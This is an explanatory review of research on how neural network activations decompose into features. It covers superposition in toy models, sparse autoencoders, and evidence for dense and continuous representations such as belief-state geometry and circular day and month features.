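# Sparse, dense or mixed: how neural network activations decompose into features, and how to test for superposition in toy models

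## Features, sparsity and superposition

An artificial neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input. The length of the vector is the layer's width, which is commonly in the thousands in a language model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation, and much of the work in this field is finding out what the numbers in an activation vector represent.

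A single entry of a network's activation vector, called a neuron, seldom represents anything simple. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. In the simplest account, the network represents each feature along one direction in the space of possible activation vectors, and that direction can involve many neurons.

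Researchers disagree about what these features are like. Some expect a very large set, with only a few active on any one input. Others expect a small number of continuous quantities that are always present to some degree. A mixture of the two is also possible. The question is hard to settle on a trained language model because nobody has a list of its true features to check an answer against. Much of the evidence therefore comes from toy models, which are small networks or artificial data sets whose features the experimenter chose beforehand.

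### The additive model

The usual starting point is an equation that treats the activation vector as a sum. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write d for the number of features and m for the width of the layer. Feature i has a value fᵢ, which changes with the input, and a direction wᵢ, which is a fixed list of m numbers. The activation vector h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

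h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The sum has d terms, and W is the matrix with the d directions as its columns. For example, a layer of width three might have two features, "is written in French" with direction (1, 0, 2) and "mentions a dog" with direction (0, 3, 1). If the French feature has value 1 and the dog feature has value 2, the activation vector is (1, 6, 4).

Only the step from features to activation vector is linear here. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also found it surprisingly hard to define a feature. "Any function of the input" would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, while "anything a human understands" would exclude structure that people have not yet discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would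 reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks follow the equation, at least approximately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are best represented by linear features, from a weak version, that some are. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and they consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

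Suppose the equation holds and every direction has length one. The simplest way to read feature i back from h is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives fᵢ plus an interference term ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ for every other feature j, where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the overlap between the two directions. The interference vanishes when the directions are all at right angles to each other, but a space of m dimensions can hold at most m such directions, so some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

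### Three meanings of "dense"

The literature uses the word "dense" for three different things, and arguments about sparse and dense representations go wrong when they slide between them.

A vector is dense if few of its entries are zero. *Latent Terms* (2026), for example, uses the word this way when it describes a sparse autoencoder turning a "dense activation" into a longer list that is mostly zeros. Whether a vector is dense in this sense depends on the choice of axes, not on how many features are active. A single active feature with the direction (1, 2, −1, 3) makes all four entries nonzero.

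A feature is dense if it is non-zero on a large share of inputs. The threshold is a convention. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets it at one token in ten, where a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text. The paper applies this threshold to the entries of a sparse autoencoder, which might not match the network's own features. A signal for a token's position in its sentence is a natural candidate for a dense feature, since every token has a position.

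The third usage concerns a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be built from a limited set of directions. An activation vector can vary mostly within a subspace of far fewer than m dimensions, and that subspace is then in use on practically every input. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank, which equals the full width if the data vary equally in all directions and falls to one if they vary along a single line. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for the outputs of attention blocks, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It was around 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, 60% is still nearly 2,500 dimensions, so "low-dimensional" is a relative term here.

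A subspace can be active on most inputs even when every feature in it is sparse. For example, if a thousand features are each active on one input in a hundred, and their directions all lie within the same ten dimensions, then about ten of them will be active in that subspace on a typical input.

### How often and how many

Sparsity can refer to how often a given feature is active across inputs or to how many features are active on a given input. Neuroscientists have separate names for the two. In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, for instance, lifetime sparseness concerns the share of stimuli for which one unit is active, and population sparseness concerns the share of units active for one stimulus.

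The average number of features active at once is the sum of their individual rates, so the same average can come from very different mixtures of rates. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active per input, so the average feature is active on about one input in 480. But they assigned individual features base rates from 0.0005 to 0.4, so a code that is very sparse by the number of active features still contains some features that are dense by the standard of Sun and colleagues.

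Even if each feature is rarely active, many can be active at once. With 100,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, an average of 1,000 are active per input. The number of active features per input can also stay the same while each feature becomes rarer. The sparse autoencoders in *Llama Scope* (2024) always keep 50 entries active per token, so a typical entry fires less often in the wider ones.

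Interference depends on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap among d unit-length directions in m dimensions. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between pairs is therefore at least 0.035. If 34 features are active at equal strength and the overlaps have random signs, the interference on any one reading is roughly a fifth of the signal. With a thousand active, it would exceed the signal.

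### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Their formal test, that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, concerns the directions alone and leaves open whether anything could recover the feature values from h. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, closed that gap with a definition in two parts. A set of features is in superposition if

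1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, so that ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is not zero; and
2. there is a decoder, meaning some function from h to estimates of the features, that recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

They measure recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the feature's average. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this score, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. The definition does not require more features than dimensions, so two directions in a plane at an angle of 80 degrees qualify. Establishing the interesting case, where d is greater than m, also requires counting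 the features.

The definition also separates superposition from polysemantic neurons, which people often take as a sign of it. Start with two features in a layer of two neurons, one feature per neuron, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The first becomes (1, 1)/√2 and the second (−1, 1)/√2, and the activation vector is

h = ( (f₁ − f₂)/√2 , (f₁ + f₂)/√2 )

Each neuron now responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, and adding the two entries and dividing by √2 recovers f₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system.

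Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the activation vector separately, this favors features that line up with the coordinate axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis "privileged". The residual stream has no such pressure toward alignment. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, which they still consider a hypothesis for large language models.

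### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of real superposition, which Shi and colleagues work through, needs only a single number. Let f₁ and f₂ be on/off features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, independently of each other. Store them in opposite directions on one line:

h = f₁ − f₂

The directions are 1 and −1, their inner product is −1, and so the overlap could not be larger. To read the features back, use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h) and the estimate of f₂ is ReLU(−h). There are four possible inputs:

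| f₁, f₂ | Probability | At p = 0.05 | h | Estimates of f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 (both wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features are on. They then cancel, and h is the same as if both were off. The mean squared error for each feature is thus p², and since an on/off feature has variance p(1 − p),

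R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. For a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are in superposition whenever p is below about 0.09.

A linear readout does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, it gives 0.55 when only f₁ is on and −0.45 when only f₂ is on, where the correct value is 0. Its R² is exactly 0.5 for every value of p, because a linear function can't discard the negative values of h. So a linear probe, the standard tool for checking whether a layer contains particular information, can get a mediocre score for a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

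With the ReLU readout, sharing the line gives a total error of 2p². Giving the whole dimension to f₁ and always answering 0 for f₂ gives a total error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error for any p below one half, and at p = 0.05 the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison slightly favors sharing, since a better answer for the dropped feature is its average. That answer reduces the error from dropping f₂ to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below one third. The best linear readout of the shared line also has a total error of p(1 − p), so sharing gains nothing without the nonlinearity.

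The arrangement extends to more dimensions. Three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, have overlaps of −1/2, and a ReLU removes the interference as long as only one feature is active and no feature is negative. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero and no decoder can recover them. Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in networks they trained on sparse artificial data.

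### Estimating features from activations

In these examples the directions were known. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate them from a large collection of activation vectors, and three methods are common. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation in the data each one carries. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same procedure after subtracting the average. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes independent component analysis (ICA) as a search for directions that are statistically independent and non-Gaussian (the values along them do not follow a bell curve). In their standard forms, these methods return at most m directions.

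A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return many more. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns h into a longer list z of non-negative numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original vector from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets b_enc and b_dec so as to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

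‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The sum, called the L1 penalty, pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared distance. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. A latent is an entry of z together with the matching column of W_dec, and the L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The decoder has the same form as the additive model, with latents in place of features, but a low loss does not show that the latents match the features.

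## The case for sparse features

The argument for sparse features starts with the data. A network could usefully track a very large number of properties, and nearly all of them are absent from any given input. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have learned facts about people of modest prominence, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. There are probably more such people than any model has neurons, so a network that gave each property it tracked its own dimension would have to leave most properties out.

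Storing the extra properties along overlapping directions causes interference, but the example of two features on one line shows how little this can hurt performance when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear. On this view, the extra features help the network more than the interference hurts it. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a noisy simulation of a much larger network, in which each feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. Many features can fit because the number of nearly perpendicular directions, to within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with m.

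### The toy model

Training may not find an arrangement even when there is room for one. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that a neural network had learned one, so they built a very small network. Each input is a list of d feature values. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and p is the same for all features in most runs. An active feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature's value is zero. Each feature also has a fixed importance Iᵢ, which represents how much a real task would depend on it.

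The network has to squeeze these d values into m numbers and then rebuild them:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

For a single feature, the second line becomes f̂ᵢ = ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ), which is the inner-product readout with an offset and a ReLU added. The decoder is "tied": it uses the same directions as the encoder, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The offset lets the network output the average value for a feature it has dropped. A negative offset can also cancel the small false readings that interference causes. Elhage and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that a real network applies a similar function whenever it computes with its features.

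Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, on average over the inputs:

I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + I₃(f₃ − f̂₃)² + …

This loss does not directly reward overlapping directions, but the experimenter chooses the sparsity, the bottleneck and the form of the decoder, which all affect whether directions overlap. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

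### From separate dimensions to shared ones

With 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, the linear network keeps the five most important features at right angles to one another and drops the other fifteen at every level of sparsity, much as PCA would. The ReLU network does the same when every feature is always active. As the features become rarer, it starts to store more than five. The less important ones share dimensions first, in antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions), while the most important ones still have dimensions to themselves. When the features are very rare, all of them share dimensions. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions went through the same stages.

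When a toy network has to represent five features in two dimensions, it stores more of them as they become sparser. If the features are always active, the network stores two of them at right angles. If each is zero on 80% of inputs, it stores four as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

The loss explains this order. For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result to show that training in effect minimises the sum of two terms:

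Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, because ‖wᵢ‖, the length of a feature's direction, is about one for a stored feature and zero for a dropped one. The second term grows with every overlap between feature directions, whether positive or negative. In a linear network, storing more than m features never lowers the total loss.

The ReLU changes the second term, and sparsity decides how much that matters. If 20 features are each active on 1% of inputs, then 82% of inputs have no active feature, about 17% have exactly one, and under 2% have more. If each is active half the time, nearly every input has several. So for rare features the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with one active feature. When that feature has value 1, they contribute

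Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. Antipodal pairs have only negative overlaps, which is why they appear first. In a pentagon, each direction has an overlap of −0.81 with each of the two far ones and +0.31 with each of its two neighbours, so the network also needs a negative offset. Removing the neighbours' false readings completely, while still reading a value of 1 as 1, would require an offset of −0.45 and directions with a squared length of 1.45. A feature with value 0.5 would then read as 0.28. The trained networks learned a slight negative offset, which leaves some of the interference.

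The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues mapped this for two features in one dimension, varying p and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. The calculation is like the earlier one for on/off features, except that the values now vary and the two features can differ in importance. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second an importance I of at most 1. Dropping the second feature and always answering with its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing the two in opposite directions costs (1 + I)p²/6, since both estimates are wrong by the smaller of the two values whenever both features are active. Sharing is cheaper when

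p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The threshold is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second feature has a tenth of the importance of the first. At the threshold, the better solution jumps from one set of weights to the other, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

Comments published with the paper qualify the result. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the offsets, and found that in some regions the best weights change gradually rather than abruptly. He also found another solution when both features are common and important. It gives them nearly the same direction, so the network can output only a blend of the two. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the original diagrams but found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced several of the main results.

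### Polytopes and correlated features

When all features are equally important, their arrangements become very regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features in 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, they formed small groups, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. The groups took the shapes of a few familiar polytopes (polygons, polyhedra and their equivalents in other dimensions).

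| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Antipodal pairs were the best solution over a wide range of sparsity. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The second term of the loss acts like this repulsion. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their model and "too elegant to be true".

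Making one feature different from the rest distorts the shape. For example, if five features form a pentagon and each is active on 5% of inputs, making one rarer lets the others move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon changes into two antipodal pairs, and the network stops representing the rare feature.

Correlations have a larger effect. When Elhage and colleagues linked features so that they were always active together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. With three linked pairs in a plane, the network kept all six features distinct as long as each was active on less than about 5% of inputs. At higher rates it merged the pairs one after another, storing only (f₁ + f₂)/√2 for each and losing the difference. Above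 about 50%, its solution matched that of PCA. The same network and loss therefore produce a low-dimensional code rather than superposition when features are common and correlated.

All these networks only store features and read them back. To test whether a network can also compute with overlapping features, Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The direct method needs two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs exactly. With dense inputs, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons served several features, and at 0.1% all of them served many. At intermediate levels, some neurons in the layer served one feature and others were polysemantic, as researchers also find in real networks.

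### How much width sparse features need

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a long list of mostly zero numbers can be recovered from a small number of linear measurements. An activation vector h = Wf fits this description, with m measurements of d feature values. If at most k features are active at once, the width needed depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues compare two cases:

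- Sparse optimisation, which searches for a sparse list of feature values that would produce h, can succeed with a width of about k log(d/k), provided that the directions are random or similarly well spread.
- A single linear map that reads every feature to within a fixed error, on every allowed input, needs a width of nearly k², again with some logarithmic factors.

The first quantity is roughly the information needed to specify which k of the d features are active. The second comes from the worst case, in which all k interference terms have the same sign. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so these terms add up to about k/√m, and keeping the error below ε requires a width of k²/ε².

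With a million features (d) and 100 active at once (k), k log(d/k) is about 920 and k² is 10,000. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for estimating how width grows than for estimating actual widths. Ten times as many features would add only about 230 to k log(d/k).

A layer of a network can't run an optimisation procedure on every input, so neither formula quite applies to the toy model's decoder. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analysed that decoder for on/off features, considering only whether it identifies the active ones. If the features are active at random and their directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, it succeeds with high probability when up to about m/log d features are active. The number has to stay around √m for it to succeed on every possible input, even with the most evenly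 spaced directions. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, again ignoring constants, these limits are about 356 and 64. A single ReLU therefore gets close to the sparse-optimisation rate on typical inputs. But the features in this proof are independent, and features that tend to occur together could make the inputs on which the decoder fails common.

The mathematics also limits the number of features. A space can hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, but this does not guarantee that several features can be read back at once. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features raises the average number active at once. Elhage and colleagues show that the width must then grow at least in proportion to d·p·log(1/p), where d is the number of features, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. Ignoring constants, the limit is about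 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

### A 512-neuron layer

The evidence from trained language models is less direct. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could break a layer's activation vectors into parts that make sense. They chose about the simplest case available, a language model with one attention block followed by one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer, and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

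One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds in the same way. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Since the SAE is trained without information about how later parts of the model use the layer, this effect is a separate check that the model uses the latent.

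One author scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activity and not only the strongest. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis. A single rater from the research team is weak evidence, though tests in which a language model wrote the explanations also favoured the latents. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, measured by the loss. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random start. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the latents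 mostly responded to single tokens or made no sense.

It is less clear how many features the layer has. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, which still leaves seven times as many latents as neurons. But the number depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. At least some of these splits follow real distinctions. Of the three base64 latents, one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to strings that encode ordinary text. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

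These results changed how Bricken and colleagues pictured superposition. In the toy models, features repel each other and spread out evenly, but related latents in the language model have similar directions. The researchers suspect this is mainly because those latents have similar effects on the output. They also suggest that some features may form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number of features to find. They remained agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features, but became more confident in some version of the superposition hypothesis.

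"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an abandoned attempt to train language models whose neurons each represent one thing. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons remained polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though its activation doesn't distinguish between its two features.

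Later work has mostly applied SAEs to much larger models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B and, in the Llama Scope project, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, the latents have been useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings. The survey also cites cases where an SAE splits one feature into several latents, and SAEs that score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations even though their directions have barely changed from their random starting values. Applying SAEs to larger models has therefore shown that the method carries over to them, but hasn't settled whether the latents are the models' own features.

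### Predictions and conditions

The sparse view predicts that a layer has many more feature directions than dimensions, and that each direction can be read and has its own effect on the output. A layer that held only a few always-active quantities would not need more directions than dimensions. The sparse view also predicts that neurons become more polysemantic as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues cite the image classifier InceptionV1, whose later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Those layers plausibly represent rarer features, such as floppy ears instead of edges, but nobody had directly measured how rare these features were.

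Mutually exclusive features should be the most likely to share dimensions. The neuron that responds to several non-English languages fits this prediction, since a text is rarely in two languages at once. Interference should also have effects that differ between training runs. In the two models of Bricken and colleagues, the activities of the Arabic-script latents correlate at 0.91, but their effects on the whole vocabulary correlate at only 0.23. Both latents raise the probability of Arabic characters. They differ mostly in small effects on unrelated tokens, which Bricken and colleagues interpret as interference.

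The superposition hypothesis also predicts vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. In the toy model, an attacker can disturb an important feature by changing the many others that overlap with it. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this result to real networks, where other explanations for adversarial examples exist.

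Elhage and colleagues claimed to have shown that superposition can be the "ground truth" of a network, and not merely a convenient way to describe one. But they had shown this only for small ReLU networks in some regimes, and they said it was very unclear what would generalise. They expected superposition itself, and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the polytopes.

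Which regime a real network is in depends on how rare and how important its features are, and Elhage and colleagues had no way to measure either. They also had no statistical test for superposition and did not know whether larger models would need less of it. Sharing neurons among features is an advantage only if neurons are the scarce resource. If a network only had to compute its active neurons, it could give each feature its own neuron with little extra computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks of neurons on each input.

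## The case for dense and continuous representations

Critics of the sparse view argue that many of the variables a network has to track have some value on every input, so they don't fit that view's description of an activation vector as a few items picked from a very long list. A few such variables can also describe a huge number of situations because their values combine. Twenty variables with ten values each distinguish 10²⁰ situations, and a network that gives each variable its own subspace needs at most 180 dimensions for them, nine per variable. Such a network could represent far more situations than it has dimensions without superposition.

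The view has several versions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A network may combine a few variables that are always in use, have features that need more than one direction, or represent quantities that vary continuously.

### Combinations of a few variables

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives a small example of a compositional code. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with one variable for colour (red, blue or green) and one for shape (circle, triangle or square). Six directions can represent all nine coloured shapes, but an SAE with spare latents might still learn nine, one for each combination.

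The L1 penalty is lower when a combination such as "red circle" has its own latent. Suppose the six directions are orthogonal and have length one, and the vector for a red circle is r + c. With one latent per direction, the SAE needs two active latents with value 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent with direction (r + c)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The larger dictionary is sparser and has a lower loss, and each of its latents has a clear meaning, but the network has only six directions. So finding seven times as many latents as neurons in the 512-neuron layer does not by itself show that the layer had more features than dimensions.

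Whether a compositional code is dense depends on what counts as a feature. If the three colours are equally common, "red" is active on a third of inputs, which is dense by the one-in-ten standard. If a variable has a hundred equally common values, each value is active on only 1% of inputs, even though the variable always has a value.

### A belief-state experiment

The clearest example of a continuous, always-active representation comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the theory of optimal prediction. Suppose a process with hidden states generates a sequence of tokens. An observer cannot see the current state, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each possible state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is a belief state. Shai and colleagues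 expected a transformer trained only to predict the next token to represent the belief state in its residual stream.

Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. If the current probability of state i is bᵢ, its probability after the next token is proportional to

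eᵢ(0.9bᵢ + 0.05(1 − bᵢ))

where eᵢ is 0.85 if the token matches state i and 0.075 if it does not. Dividing the three results by their sum gives the new belief state.

| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted toward that token's corner. Repeating this for many tokens produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal. The theory predicts this specific shape before anyone looks at the network.

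The network was a transformer with four layers and a width of 64, which read up to ten tokens at a time. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible sequence, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and worked out the correct belief state at each position. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offsets c that best satisfied

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of 64 activations and b is the belief state. The regression reproduced the fractal closely. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

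A regression with 64 inputs can fit many shapes, so the researchers checked that it had not forced the data into the expected one. When they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, the error hardly changed. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

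The Mess3 result could also arise because the network represents its next-token prediction, which the last layer needs anyway. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659b_A, so the belief state and the prediction contain the same information. Shai and colleagues tried a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but not for later ones. The distances between points recovered from the network matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. But the regression recovered this geometry only when it used all the layers together, which also gave it several times as many inputs.

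The experiment does not show how the network updates its belief state, or that later computation uses it in this form. The task also did not require a linear representation, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without one. The processes have at most five hidden states. A process that generates natural language would have far more states than any model has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect a language model to compress its belief state somehow.

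### Several beliefs at once

If the world consists of separate parts, a network can represent a belief about each part instead of one belief about all their combinations. For N parts with three states each, the combined belief varies in 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need only 2N. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Transformers learn factored representations*.

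They ran five processes in parallel, three of them Mess3, and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The tokens gave no sign of having parts. A combined belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would vary in 10 in total. In a trained transformer of width 120, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 135 that the combined belief would have needed. Transformers of width 480, which had room for the combined belief, gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly orthogonal, with 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled.

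The separate beliefs lose no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of tokens replaced, they stayed near ten dimensions. With more tokens replaced, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias toward separating the world into parts, even when this makes their predictions worse.

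These networks combine a compositional code with continuous, always-active quantities. Directions within each subspace overlap without interfering, because nearby points represent beliefs that lead to similar predictions. Shai and colleagues suggest that such subspaces may help explain why some SAE latents are dense.

However, the experimenters had put five always-present variables into the data, and the networks represented those five. Elhage and colleagues used rare, independent features and found superposition. These results show what networks do with a given kind of data, but not which kind natural language is.

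### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for multidimensional features in models trained on ordinary text. Any two features span a plane, so the search requires a criterion for a truly two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and features for different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually non-zero.

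To find candidate multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's latents by how similar their directions were, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Their groups' scores ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, respectively. The researchers did not know why they had not found more interpretable shapes. There may be few of them, or the method may miss those with more than two dimensions.

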